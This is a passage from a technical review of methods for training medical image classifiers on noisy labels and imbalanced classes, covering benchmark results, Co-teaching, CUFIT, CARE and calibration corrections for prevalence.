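| VolMinNet | 77 / 72 / 54 | 59 / 48 / 48 | 62 / 57 / 54 | 39 / 39 / 29 |
| SCE | 90 / 90 / 56 | 59 / 55 / 56 | 66 / 66 / 66 | 49 / 38 / 40 |
| CDR | 82 / 82 / 59 | 54 / 53 / 51 | 70 / 67 / 68 | 42 / 36 / 38 |
| Co-teaching | 92 / 90 / 87 | 48 / 37 / 38 | 63 / 63 / 62 | 37 / 36 / 35 |
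| Co-teaching+ | 83 / 81 / 66 | 49 / 45 / 47 | 54 / 53 / 51 | 28 / 27 / 20 |
| CoDis | 92 / 88 / 86 | 50 / 43 / 42 | 54 / 51 / 52 | 38 / 36 / 34 |
| JoCoR | 81 / 71 / 54 | 47 / 44 / 41 | 65 / 62 / 63 | 40 / 34 / 35 |
| DISC | 87 / 84 / 82 | 48 / 44 / 45 | 55 / 54 / 54 | 40 / 34 / 31 |
| DivideMix | 92 / 88 / 82 | 54 / 53 / 41 | 67 / 67 / 54 | 34 / 34 / 21 |

Co-teaching's strongest apparent advantage, on PathMNIST with 50% symmetric noise, came almost entirely from comparing it with a network that had trained for too long. At the last epoch, Co-teaching's accuracy was 83%, compared with 52% for plain training, 57% for VolMinNet and 59% for SCE. When checkpoints were chosen on noisy validation labels, plain training reached 93% and Co-teaching 88%.

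Early stopping alone wasn't enough under instance-dependent noise. On PathMNIST, with checkpoints selected on validation data, SCE and Co-teaching both reached 90%, compared with 76% for plain training. At the same noise rate, Co-teaching and DivideMix also gained 13 to 15 points on the blood cell and organ datasets. At 90% noise, no method reached 33% on any dataset, even at its best epoch.

The skin lesions were an exception. With 50% noise, validation-selected accuracy was 67% for plain training, 66% for Co-teaching, 67% for DivideMix and 69% for DISC. Labeling every lesion a mole would also give about 67% accuracy, so these networks may have learned very little about the other six classes. With 20% noise, plain training scored 81%, compared with 74% for Co-teaching and 72% for DivideMix.

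On the real labels of DRTiD, last-epoch accuracy was 46% for plain training, 38% for Co-teaching and 56% for SCE. The paper's text says only SCE beat plain training, but its table also shows VolMinNet, CDR and Co-teaching+ ahead. With validation-selected checkpoints, plain training reached 59% and beat all ten methods. On Kaggle DR+, the best methods matched plain training but did not beat it.

Several methods did better than plain training on CheXpert, with VolMinNet and SCE ahead by four or five points. The test set was probably small. About two-thirds of the reported scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 274 films, and a test set that size would give each score a margin of error of nearly six points.

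Ma and colleagues also modified DivideMix and DISC by adding label smoothing early in training, reverse cross-entropy, and a separate confidence threshold for each class. The modified DISC had the highest last-epoch accuracy on all three real datasets, but it beat the best original method by about one point or less. With checkpoints selected on validation data, it scored 58% on DRTiD, 69% on Kaggle DR+ and 41% on CheXpert, compared with 59%, 67% and 34% for plain training.

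### Why success on artificial noise doesn't carry over

Even the benchmark's instance-dependent noise is easier to handle than real errors. The researchers drew each image's chance of being mislabelled at random from a bell curve around the chosen noise rate, and used a trained network only to choose a plausible wrong class. Clear and blurred images were therefore mislabelled equally often. In a clinic, annotators make more mistakes on difficult images, so a high loss can mean either a wrong label or a difficult image with the right label.

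For example, a network might give an untypical but correctly labelled melanoma a melanoma probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.6. It might give an odd-looking mole wrongly labelled "melanoma" a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.5. Small-loss selection would keep the wrong label and reject the right one. It also tends to reject correctly labelled images of rare classes, because they often have high losses.

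Li and Wang measured how well losses separate correct labels from wrong ones on skin lesion images with 40% of the labels changed. With symmetric noise, 95% of the labels were correct among the 39% of images with the lowest losses. With asymmetric noise, 82% were correct among nearly the same share of images. When they kept about 60% of the images under asymmetric noise, 68% of the labels were correct, compared with the 60% expected from choosing images at random.

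Co-teaching also requires an estimate of the noise rate. In tests with artificial label errors, researchers know the rate exactly because they added the errors, and LNMBench used it to set how many images to keep. For clinical data, they usually have to guess it. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the forget rate (the share of images rejected) is 30%, at least two-thirds of the rejected images have correct labels. De Vos and colleagues varied the forget rate and found that setting it too high did more harm than setting it too low.

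One version of Co-teaching doesn't need the noise rate. It draws a random threshold, averaging about 0.94, and keeps the images to whose recorded class the network gives a probability above it. Occasional lower thresholds admit some hard cases. On everyday photographs with 45% of the labels changed to a neighbouring class, it reached 88% accuracy, compared with 78% for ordinary Co-teaching and 51% for plain training. The gain was much smaller on 21,837 real electrocardiograms, where the AUROC was 0.917 with the method and 0.913 without it, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Accuracy rose from 62% to 64%, perhaps mainly because the network got better at the common classes.

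Li and Tarroni instead estimate the noise rate from the distribution of losses. They add random errors to other medical datasets at known rates, train a network on each, and fit a formula that predicts the noise rate from the share of examples at each level of loss. To be safe, they then reject slightly fewer examples than the estimate implies. Because the formula is fitted to random errors, it would probably underestimate systematic errors, which produce low losses once a network has learned them.

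Selecting a checkpoint with noisy validation labels lowers performance further. On DRTiD, the selected checkpoint scored only two points below the best epoch for plain training, but about 11 points below it for both Co-teaching and VolMinNet. On CheXpert, the checkpoint selected for plain training performed worse than the last epoch. The DRTiD validation set had only 400 photographs, so some of these differences are due to chance. A larger set would reduce this chance variation, but it would still favor checkpoints that repeat errors shared by the training and validation labels.

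Having an expert re-read the validation set is therefore a better use of time than trying several noise-tolerant methods. At one minute per image, re-reading 400 photographs takes less than seven hours. Every method in this section has settings to tune, so all would benefit from the corrected labels.

### What pretrained image models change

Wrong labels can't affect features that a network learned without labels. In linear probing, developers freeze those features and train only a final layer. This leaves the network little capacity to memorise individual images, but it also prevents the features from adapting to medical images. A common compromise is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights inside the frozen network, though it can memorise wrong labels.

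Yu, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Fine-tuning of Vision Foundation Model for Medical Image Classification*, combine the two in a method called CUFIT. Three parts share one frozen network and train at the same time:

1. A final layer trains on every image.
2. A first adapter trains only on images for which the final layer's prediction matches the recorded label.
3. A second adapter trains only on images for which the first adapter's prediction matches the recorded label. This adapter makes the predictions for new patients.

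Selection by agreement doesn't require knowing the noise rate. The final layer selects few images, but most of them have correct labels. The first adapter can then identify more of the correct labels and passes a larger set to the second adapter.

The researchers tested CUFIT with artificial label noise in images of skin lesions (HAM10000) and retinal photographs (APTOS-2019). To test it on real errors, they trained on 35,126 retinal photographs from EyePACS, where an estimated 30% to 40% of labels are wrong, and evaluated on two other collections. The table gives accuracy at the end of training.

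| Training | HAM10000, 40% symmetric noise | APTOS-2019, 40% symmetric noise | EyePACS, real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 56.1% | 69.9% | 27.5% |
| Final layer only | 71.0% | 79.5% | 59.0% |
| Adapter | 54.9% | 77.2% | 62.3% |
| Adapter with Co-teaching | 74.3% | 79.5% | 62.2% |
| Adapter with JoCoR | 73.9% | 76.0% | 63.9% |
| CUFIT | 79.1% | 81.6% | 64.4% |

CUFIT came first in all three columns. It beat an ordinary adapter by 24 points on the skin lesions but by only 2 points on the real labels, where JoCoR was half a point behind CUFIT. With each class weighted equally, CUFIT's accuracy on the real labels was 53.9%, compared with 48.5% for Co-teaching. Co-teaching was better at recognising normal eyes but worse at recognising diseased ones. The study gives no results for an adapter with early stopping, so some of the larger gains may only reflect memorisation of wrong labels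 late in training.

Li and Wang adapted CUFIT to small classifiers on top of a completely frozen network. They describe selection by agreement as their own change, although the original method already used it. These figures are balanced accuracies on their skin-lesion collection, where plain training includes class weights.

| Training | No added noise | 40% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
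| Plain | 68.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| Label smoothing | 69.3% | 46.3% | 55.1% |
| ELR | 63.4% | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| Co-teaching | 63.2% | 50.5% | 35.1% |
| DivideMix | 62.1% | 49.7% | 52.1% |
| Adapted CUFIT | 66.0% | 51.9% | 56.7% |

The best method depends on the kind of noise. Under symmetric noise, ELR scored ten points higher than plain training and Co-teaching scored five points higher. Under asymmetric noise, ELR gave no improvement and Co-teaching scored 18 points lower than plain training. On blood cells, whose classes are more evenly sized, ELR was the best of the methods compared under both kinds of noise, and it raised balanced accuracy from 82% to 96% under asymmetric noise.

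When no label errors were added, every method in the table except label smoothing scored two to six points lower than plain training. A developer whose audit finds few errors may therefore lose accuracy by using one of those methods.

When Li and Wang selected the same number of images by loss and by agreement, the low-loss images had correct labels more often, by 13 points with symmetric noise and 3 points with asymmetric noise. This result doesn't fully support their conclusion that small-loss selection fails with frozen networks.

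A newer method gives each training image its own level of trust. Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026), in *LiNC*, train on a mixture of the recorded label and the network's prediction:

target = α × recorded label + (1 − α) × prediction

The trust α starts at 1 for every image. It falls when −log p(recorded class) exceeds the entropy of the prediction, the same comparison that active label cleaning uses to rank images for an expert. After five epochs, the method sorts the images into three groups by trust. The network eventually relabels only the group with the lowest trust, which protects many ambiguous cases from false corrections.

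The researchers tested LiNC on ten medical image collections, training only the last block and final layer of a pretrained network. The network still memorised wrong labels. On PathMNIST with 50% symmetric noise, plain training fell from 94.9% at its best epoch to 50.6% at the last. LiNC ended at 80.3%, but its best epoch was no better than that of plain training. At this noise rate, the two methods' best epochs were within one point of each other on six of the ten collections, and LiNC's was about four or five points higher on the other four. The paper reports no results for asymmetric or real noise.

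A suitable pretrained network with early stopping on expert-checked validation labels is a sensible starting point for a new project. SCE is easy to add because it changes only the loss. CUFIT is worth testing if an adapter still memorises wrong labels. A more complicated method is justified only if it beats this combination on correctly labelled data, with every method stopped at its own best checkpoint.

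### Images that belong to none of the listed classes

All the methods so far assume that the true class is one of the dataset's classes. *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (2018) calls label errors that fit this assumption closed-set noise. In open-set noise, the true class is not among the dataset's classes, as when a skin collection with seven classes includes a wart labelled "dermatofibroma". Similarly, the classes in EyePACS are grades of diabetic eye disease, and Yu and colleagues note that some images labelled "normal" may show glaucoma or drusen (deposits under the retina).

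*Instance Correction for Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (2021) explains why the usual corrections fail when an image's true class isn't on the label list. A transition matrix has rows only for listed classes, so it can't describe how an unlisted wart got its label. Relabelling methods such as DivideMix choose a new label from the same list, so the new label is also wrong. Small-loss selection excludes the wart only if its loss is high, but images from outside the list often resemble the class they are labelled as, so their loss may be low. *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module* (2025) gives the example of a leopard in a collection of cats.

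Images that belong to none of the listed classes are a harder problem in medicine, where even the listed classes look alike. *Unleashing the potential of open-set noisy samples against label noise* (2025) presents ENCOFA, a method that uses these outside images rather than discarding them. It treats them as an additional class and trains the network to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart, giving less weight to pairs with unreliable labels. It also creates varied versions of the outside images' features, which take up some of the capacity the network could otherwise use to memorise wrong labels. ENCOFA did better than six other methods on two datasets with artificial noise and one with real noise.

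If experts re-read a sample and find many images of conditions outside the seven listed diagnoses, developers can add an "other" class and label some examples for it. These conditions will probably appear in the clinic too, and a classifier without an "other" class has to give every wart one of the seven diagnoses.

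## When rare classes are also mislabelled

Corrections for class imbalance and corrections for label noise can work against each other. Giving a rare class extra weight amplifies the effect of its wrong labels, while methods that treat a high loss as a sign of mislabelling tend to reject the class's correct labels.

### What balancing does to wrong labels

Of the 10,000 films in the first section, 585 have a positive label and 9,415 have a negative one. Balancing the two classes gives each positive label about 16 times the weight of a negative label (9,415/585).

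| | Films | Share of total weight, plain training | Share after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, labelled diseased | 90 | 1% | 8% |
| Healthy, labelled diseased | 495 | 5% | 42% |
| Healthy, labelled healthy | 9,405 | 94% | 50% |
| Diseased, labelled healthy | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Wrong labels had 5% of the influence on training and now have 42%.

With unlimited data, this wouldn't change the network's decisions. Before balancing, the network's output approaches 0.85p + 0.05, where p is the true probability of disease. Balancing multiplies the odds of that output by 16, so an output of 0.0585 before balancing becomes 0.5 after it. That corresponds to p = 0.01, which is also the decision boundary of a balanced network trained on perfect labels.

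But the noise raises the balanced output for a film that is certainly healthy from 0 to 46%, so a slight overestimate pushes it over the cut-off. A network trained on only 90 genuine cases will make many such errors on the 9,900 healthy films.

### What noise methods do to rare cases

Early in training, a network has learned little beyond the class frequencies. It gives every film a 5.85% probability of disease, so a positive label has a loss of 2.8 and a negative label a loss of 0.06. Suppose Co-teaching now sets aside the 5% of films with the highest losses, which is the right number for this noise rate. All 500 will have positive labels. If the network can't yet recognise the disease, about 77 of the 90 correctly labelled cases will be among them, and the remaining positive labels will be no cleaner than before.

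Co-teaching raises its forget rate gradually to avoid this, but a warm-up long enough for the common classes may be too short for a rare one. Class weights make the problem worse if the program ranks films by weighted loss, because the weights multiply the loss on every positive label by 16.

Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Combating Noisy Labels in Long-Tailed Image Classification*, argue that existing noise methods fail on imbalanced data because they can't distinguish a mislabelled image from a correctly labelled rare one. *Learning From Long-Tailed Data With Noisy Labels* (2021) also found that separating clean examples from noisy ones works less well when classes are imbalanced. On the skin lesion data in LNMBench, Ma and colleagues found that Co-teaching and DivideMix did worse than plain training at 20% noise, which fits this pattern.

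### Three classes that Co-teaching never found

The clearest medical example comes from Li and Wang's skin-lesion tests. The table shows the sensitivity for each class after they changed 40% of the training labels to a similar class. Plain training again includes class weights.

| Class | Images | Plain | Adapted CUFIT | ELR | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 12,875 | 67% | 58% | 78% | 83% |
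| Melanoma | 4,522 | 44% | 56% | 52% | 57% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 3,323 | 49% | 53% | 33% | 84% |
| Benign keratosis | 2,624 | 39% | 38% | 13% | 45% |
| Actinic keratosis | 867 | 55% | 50% | 59% | 13% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 628 | 53% | 56% | 52% | 0% |
| Vascular lesion | 253 | 72% | 85% | 86% | 0% |
| Dermatofibroma | 239 | 50% | 57% | 53% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | | 54% | 57% | 53% | 35% |
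| Accuracy | | 57% | 55% | 59% | 68% |

(The class sizes are those of the public collection, because the sizes printed in the paper add up to only 14,241 of its 25,331 images. The paper gives an accuracy only for Co-teaching. The other three follow from the sensitivities and class sizes.)

Ranking the four methods by accuracy exactly reverses their ranking by balanced accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose Co-teaching, which missed every squamous cell carcinoma, a cancer that needs treatment.

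Li and Wang attribute the collapse to common classes filling the low-loss group, the label changes further raising the losses of rare classes, and Co-teaching applying one cut-off to all classes. The results for vascular lesions suggest that class size matters more than difficulty. These lesions were the easiest class for each of the other three methods, yet Co-teaching found none of them, probably because it discarded them before the network had learned to recognise them.

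Under symmetric noise, Co-teaching's balanced accuracy was five to seven points above that of plain training at every noise rate, but under asymmetric noise it was four points below at a 10% noise rate and 14 below at 20%. The random errors in symmetric noise are often implausible and have very high losses, so they probably make up most of the images Co-teaching rejects. An asymmetric error, such as a melanoma labelled as a mole, has a more ordinary loss, so more of the rejected images come from rare classes.

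Co-teaching also collapsed with two other pretrained networks, scoring 32% with each. It did not collapse on blood cells, whose largest class is only about five times the size of the smallest. Under the same kind of noise, it reached 94% on these images, compared with 82% for plain training. Li and Wang take this as confirmation that imbalance causes the collapse. The explanation is plausible, but the blood cells are also much easier to classify (98.5% with clean labels, against 68.4% for the skin lesions). Removing images from some of the blood-cell classes would have been a better test.

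### Overlapping losses and selection by agreement

Small-loss selection works only if correct and wrong labels have different losses. Li and Wang measured the overlap between the two loss distributions, which is 0% if they are separate and 100% if they are identical.

| Noise | Average loss, correct labels | Average loss, wrong labels | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 1.36 | 2.23 | 53% |
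| 40% symmetric | 1.58 | 2.12 | 61% |
| 40% asymmetric | 1.23 | 1.62 | 61% |

If the two groups were equally large, an overlap of 61% would allow the best possible rule based on loss to sort about 70% of the images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. That is still poor, but the paper is wrong to describe 61% of the images as impossible to sort. The paper contrasts its figures with overlaps of 20% to 30% for networks with adapters, but it takes those overlaps from earlier work instead of measuring them on the same images, so the effect of freezing the network remains uncertain.

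CUFIT instead uses selection by agreement, which keeps an example if its label is the model's most probable class, regardless of the loss. Suppose a correctly labelled dermatofibroma gets a probability of 0.30 for dermatofibroma and less for every other class, giving a loss of 1.2. A melanoma wrongly recorded as a mole gets 0.45 for mole and 0.50 for melanoma, giving a loss of 0.8. Small-loss selection favours the mislabelled melanoma because its loss is lower. Selection by agreement rejects the melanoma and keeps the dermatofibroma, so it can keep correctly labelled examples of rare classes even though the model's confidence in them is typically low.

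Agreement was steadier across noise types than small-loss selection, though it wasn't more accurate overall, as the previous section reported. The share of correct labels among the images it kept fell by 3 percentage points from symmetric to asymmetric noise, compared with 13 for small-loss selection. These figures pool all the classes, so they don't show how many correctly labelled images of rare classes each filter kept.

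Li and Wang credit the first round of filtering with 8.4 points of balanced accuracy under 40% asymmetric noise, but their comparison also replaces a single-layer classifier with a larger one. The gain is about three points over the larger classifier without filtering, and the second round of filtering adds only 0.2. The full method did no better than plain training when used with BiomedCLIP, a network pretrained on medical images.

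*Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026), a later version of the study, extends the comparison to five medical datasets and 6,000 training runs. The overlap figures and the Co-teaching collapse still hold, but the conclusions are more cautious. The first version stated that small-loss selection "fundamentally fails" with frozen networks, while the later one presents the skin lesions as a case study of a high-risk situation. ELR came first in 49 of the 150 combinations of dataset, network and noise, more than any other method, but the adapted CUFIT had the best average rank, 2.5 out of eight. The choice of method mattered most under heavy asymmetric noise, making a difference of 18.8 points, compared with 4.5 on clean data.

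### Selecting within each class

The simplest joint method applies small-loss selection to each class separately:

1. Estimate the share of wrong labels in each recorded class from the audit.
2. Train briefly on all the examples.
3. Rank the examples by loss within each recorded class, and set aside that class's own share.

For the 10,000 films, this means setting aside 85% of the positive labels and 0.1% of the negative ones. It can work even though most of the positive labels are wrong, if the errors are random. With enough data, the network's output approaches 0.90 for a diseased film and 0.05 for a healthy one, so a correct positive label has a loss of 0.1 and a wrong one has a loss of 3.0. The selection would not remove systematic errors, like those in the "emphysema" films.

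Without an audit, developers can fit DivideMix's two bell curves to the losses of each class separately, but the curves will be unreliable for a class with only 50 images.

Other methods are meant to detect wrong labels more reliably than the loss alone. Fang and colleagues compare the network's predictions for a lightly altered and a heavily altered copy of the same image, and use mismatches to identify wrong labels. *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks* combines the loss with a measure of how much an image's gradients vary during training, so that hard cases from rare classes are less likely to be mistaken for label errors.

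*NVUM* (2021) deals with chest X-rays with several labels each. Like ELR, it keeps a running average of the network's earlier outputs for each X-ray and uses this average to reduce the effect of wrong labels. Early outputs favour common findings, so NVUM accounts for class frequencies when updating the average. Otherwise, the method could preserve the early bias against rare findings along with the correct early predictions.

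### Class-aware relabelling

Relabelling can reduce the total number of errors without helping the rare classes. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) showed this in *CARE* using CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday photographs in 100 classes. They made the largest class ten times the size of the smallest and mislabelled half the images. An existing correction method, which treats all classes alike, cut the share of wrong labels from 50% to about 25%. But 59% to 70% of the labels in the rare classes were still wrong, depending on the settings, and accuracy either stayed the same or fell by almost three points.

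Their own method, CARE, uses CLIP, a general-purpose model trained to match pictures with text. It corrects labels during training:

1. For each image, collect three opinions. The first is the recorded label. The second comes from the original CLIP model, which compares the image with the name of every class. The third comes from a copy of CLIP's image network that is learning the task.
2. Count only the top few classes from each of the two models. The number allowed is larger for common classes and smaller for rare ones, so a change involving a rare class needs stronger agreement.
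3. Add the three opinions to a running total for the image, with the recorded label counting as 1. The class with the highest total becomes the new label.
4. Recount the classes using the new labels, and use these counts for logit adjustment.

Suppose an image is labelled "dermatofibroma", but the two models give melanoma probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, and neither has dermatofibroma among its top classes. Melanoma's total of 1.3 exceeds the recorded label's score of 1, so the label changes to melanoma. One model alone can't change the label, because its probability never exceeds 1.

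CARE left 28% of the labels wrong, slightly more than the older method, but accuracy rose from 79.5% to 80.9%. The paper gives two figures, 31% and 53%, for the errors that remained in the rare classes, so it is unclear how evenly CARE corrects labels across classes. In a separate comparison, accuracy rose by 5.0 points on the rare classes and fell by 1.6 points on the common ones.

Most of the performance comes from simpler steps. These are the results with an imbalance ratio of 100 and half the labels wrong:

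| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small network, plain training from scratch | 14.2% |
| CLIP without any further training | 64.4% |
| CLIP, plain fine-tuning | 63.8% |
| CLIP with logit adjustment | 75.3% |
| CLIP with logit adjustment and CARE | 76.7% |

Plain fine-tuning on these labels was slightly worse than no training. Logit adjustment added 11.5 points, and CARE added another 1.4. CARE's largest gain over logit adjustment in the main tests was 3.2 points, with 60% symmetric noise and milder imbalance. On three collections with real label errors from the web, CARE changed accuracy by −0.5 to +1.1 points.

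None of these tests used medical images, and CARE's assumptions are harder to meet in a clinic. Its theory requires both models to favour the true class on average and their errors to be independent. Both start from the same CLIP image network, so they may well misclassify the same melanomas as moles. A general model may also recognise dermatofibromas poorly, so a model pretrained on medical images and text is the better choice.

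The rule for the number of top classes needs changing too. It sets that number to the fourth root of the class size, which for HAM10000 would be nine for moles and three for dermatofibromas. HAM10000 has only seven classes, so the rule would exclude none of them for moles.

### Invariant-risk training

*Learning Robust Classifier for Imbalanced Medical Image Dataset with Noisy Labels* (2023) tries to make losses more informative before selecting samples. A network can learn accidental features of a rare class. If most of the dermatofibroma photographs include a ruler, a correctly labelled one without a ruler will have a high loss and look mislabelled.

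Invariant-risk training discourages such features by using several environments, which are versions of the training data that differ in something irrelevant to the diagnosis. A feature that truly indicates the disease should work equally well in all of them. In the usual form of the technique,

total loss = Σ R_e + λ Σ (slope of R_e)²

where R_e is the average loss in environment e. The slope shows how R_e would change if all the network's outputs were scaled up slightly. If the outputs are already right for an environment, the slope is zero. The penalty therefore favours features that need no readjustment between environments, and λ sets its strength.

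The 2023 method has two main stages:

1. Train across several environments, so that the network relies on features with a stable relation to the label. Its outputs then serve to identify suspect labels.
2. Fit curves that separate clean from noisy examples with the class taken into account, and rescale them so that one class's values are comparable with another's. Remove the examples that look noisy.

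The rescaling is meant to allow for difficulty as well as rarity, since a common class can also have high losses if it is hard to recognise. The paper reports better classification on two imbalanced, noisy clinical datasets. The method depends on misleading cues and labelling errors varying between environments. If rulers accompany dermatofibromas equally often in every environment, the penalty won't stop the model from relying on them. Nor will it correct for a labelling mistake that all the environments share.

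### An order of work

For a dataset with both problems, it makes sense to clean the rare labels before giving them more weight:

1. Use the audit to estimate how many labels in each rare class are right, not just how many labels there are. In the film example, the answer is 90, not 585.
2. Have experts check the validation set and re-read the rare positives. At one minute per film, 585 films take less than ten hours.
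3. Recalculate the class sizes. After the re-reading, the ratio of negative to positive labels rises from 16 to 110. Weights that large can make training unstable, so the next steps avoid them.
4. Train a suitable pretrained network without class weights, and choose the checkpoint by balanced accuracy on the checked validation set.
5. Correct for imbalance afterwards, by logit adjustment or by retraining the final layer. Logit adjustment should use the class frequencies in the labels that the network trained on, even if some are wrong, because those are the frequencies it learned. For retraining the final layer, use checked labels for the rare classes wherever possible.
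6. If the audit suggests that many errors remain, try selection by agreement or within each class. Avoid methods that apply one loss cut-off to the whole dataset.
7. Keep a noise method only if it improves on step 5 without sacrificing a class that matters.

### Signs of failure in per-class results

Developers should record the sensitivity and precision of every class for each method, along with the number of training images that the method keeps or relabels. Several patterns point to a particular fault:

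| Pattern | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises while a small class falls to almost zero sensitivity | The method has discarded the class | Images kept per class after each epoch |
| A rare class gains sensitivity, but its precision collapses | Class weights have amplified wrong positive labels | A sample of the false positives and of the training labels |
| Relabelling moves images mostly from rare classes to common ones | The method treats rarity as an error | An expert's reading of the changed labels |
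| Balanced accuracy holds steady while one class gets much worse | Gains elsewhere hide the loss | The classes that its images now receive |
| Sensitivity for a rare class peaks early, then falls | The network is memorising wrong labels | Results at earlier checkpoints |

The fourth pattern is that a method can do much worse on one class with almost no change in balanced accuracy. In Li and Wang's test, ELR and plain training had almost the same balanced accuracy, but ELR found only 13% of the benign keratoses, while plain training found 39%.

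The number of images the method keeps gives the earliest warning and requires no test set. If the audit found that 60% of the dermatofibroma labels were right and the method keeps only 5% of the images with that label, most of the labels it discards are correct. Sensitivity is less reliable when a class has only 20 test cases, because a fall from 12 detected cases to 10 could easily be chance, although a fall to zero would be hard to attribute to chance.

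## Setting probabilities and thresholds, and reporting the result

A network's output often differs from the patient's probability of disease. Balancing the classes inflates the output for a rare disease, and label noise can raise or lower it. Developers can usually estimate and reverse both effects, and should do so before anyone chooses a threshold.

### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the disease. A calibration plot groups patients by predicted risk and compares each group's average prediction with the share who had the disease.

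Two numbers summarise the plot, and van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, obtain both by fitting a simple equation to the test patients:

log-odds of disease = intercept + slope × predicted log-odds

With the slope fixed at 1, the intercept is the amount to add to every prediction. It is negative when the predicted risks are too high on average. A second fit estimates the slope. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, usually because the model overfitted its training data.

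Dong and colleagues instead summarized the calibration of the CXR-LT entries with the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps in the calibration plot. It is a poor choice for rare findings. If 1% of patients have a disease and a network predicts twice the true risk for everyone, the average gap is only one percentage point, which looks excellent. The calibration intercept would be about −0.7, which shows the overestimate.

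### Correcting for a changed prevalence

By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease after seeing an image are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A network trained on balanced classes learns from data in which the odds beforehand are 1. In a clinic where 2% of patients have the disease they are 0.02/0.98, or about 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is the same in both places, so it cancels:

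true odds = network's odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [s/(1 − s)]

Here π is the prevalence in the clinic and s is the share of diseased cases in the training batches. A score of 0.80 from a balanced network means odds of 4. At a prevalence of 2%, we divide these odds by 49, which gives odds of 0.082, or a probability of about 7.5%.

| Score from a balanced network | Risk at 2% prevalence | Risk at 10% prevalence |
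|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 7.5% | 31% |
| 0.95 | 28% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 67% | 92% |

Class weights have the same effect as resampling. If each positive example counts 25 times as much as a negative one, the network's odds are 25 times too high, so developers divide them by 25. With several classes, they multiply each class's probability by the ratio of its share in the clinic to its share in training, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Focal loss distorts probabilities in a way this formula doesn't describe, so developers who use it have to fit the correction to data.

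The formula assumes that diseased patients and healthy patients each look the same in both populations. If most of the training cases were advanced cancers but the clinic sees early ones, the likelihood ratios are wrong, and adjusting for prevalence won't correct them.

### What label noise does to calibration

A network trained on noisy labels can be perfectly calibrated against those labels and still give badly wrong probabilities of disease. On the 10,000 films in the first section, such a network's average output would be 5.85%, the share with a positive label, although only 1% of the patients are ill. A calibration plot drawn with the same labels would not show this error.

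If a is the share of diseased patients recorded as healthy and b the share of healthy patients recorded as diseased, solving the earlier formula for the true probability p gives

p = (output − b) / (1 − a − b)

For these films, with a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, an output of 15% means a true risk of about 12%.

When developers have also balanced the classes, the correction for balancing should come before the correction for label noise. Suppose a balanced network gives one of these films a score of 0.80. Because the network learned from recorded labels, the first correction uses the share of positive labels, 5.85%, and gives a 20% probability of a positive label. Correcting for noise then gives a 17.5% risk of disease. Skipping the noise correction and using the true prevalence of 1% in the first correction would give 3.9%, less than a quarter of the correct risk.

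Both steps need reliable flip rates, and neither works for errors that depend on the image. It is safer to estimate the intercept and slope directly on a validation set with checked labels and the natural mix of patients. The precision of the intercept depends mainly on the number of positive cases. With 20 positives, the 95% confidence interval for the correction extends by a factor of at least about 1.5 in the odds in each direction, so an estimated risk of 7.5% could be anything from 5% to 11%. With 200 positives, the factor is 1.15.

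### The case against correcting for imbalance

Many statisticians who build risk models think resampling does more harm than good. In their main example, van den Goorbergh's team used logistic regression to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant from the woman's age, the tumour's diameter and the number of small growths inside it. The data covered 3,369 premenopausal women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without resampling.

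At a threshold of 0.5, the uncorrected model had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 96%. Resampling the data and lowering the threshold to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, each gave a better balance, with sensitivity of 69% to 75% and specificity of 74% to 78%. However, the models trained on resampled data overestimated every woman's risk. At treatment thresholds of 30% or more, using them would have been worse than treating nobody.

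The team then ran 24 sets of simulations, in which 30%, 10% or 1% of patients had the disease. Resampling never raised the median AUROC. Undersampling often lowered it, most of all with rare diseases and small datasets.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) summarises later simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025) that extend the result to several machine learning algorithms. Models trained without correction were always at least as well calibrated as corrected ones, and recalibration didn't fully repair the corrected models. Andersen and colleagues also retrained models on ten real clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. The median change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the resampling method.

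The next table compares some of their calibration intercepts with the value that the prevalence formula predicts, log[π/(1 − π)].

| Outcome and model | Share with outcome | Predicted | No correction | Oversampling | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| Diabetes reported in a survey, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.71 | −1.83 | −1.47 |
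| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −0.91 | −3.16 | −0.36 |

In the first row, the formula accounts for almost all of the harm, so a single subtraction would remove it. When van den Goorbergh's team adjusted the intercept after resampling in their simulations, the median error almost disappeared. But this adjustment leaves the slope unchanged, so it doesn't correct predictions that are too extreme, which SMOTE in particular tended to produce.

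The last row shows why the formula's result needs checking. Oversampling shifted the probabilities far less than the formula predicted, perhaps because the flexible model had memorised the repeated patients. Subtracting the full 3.03 would have made the estimated risks much too low. The same could happen with a large image network, since the effect of class weights can fade as training continues.

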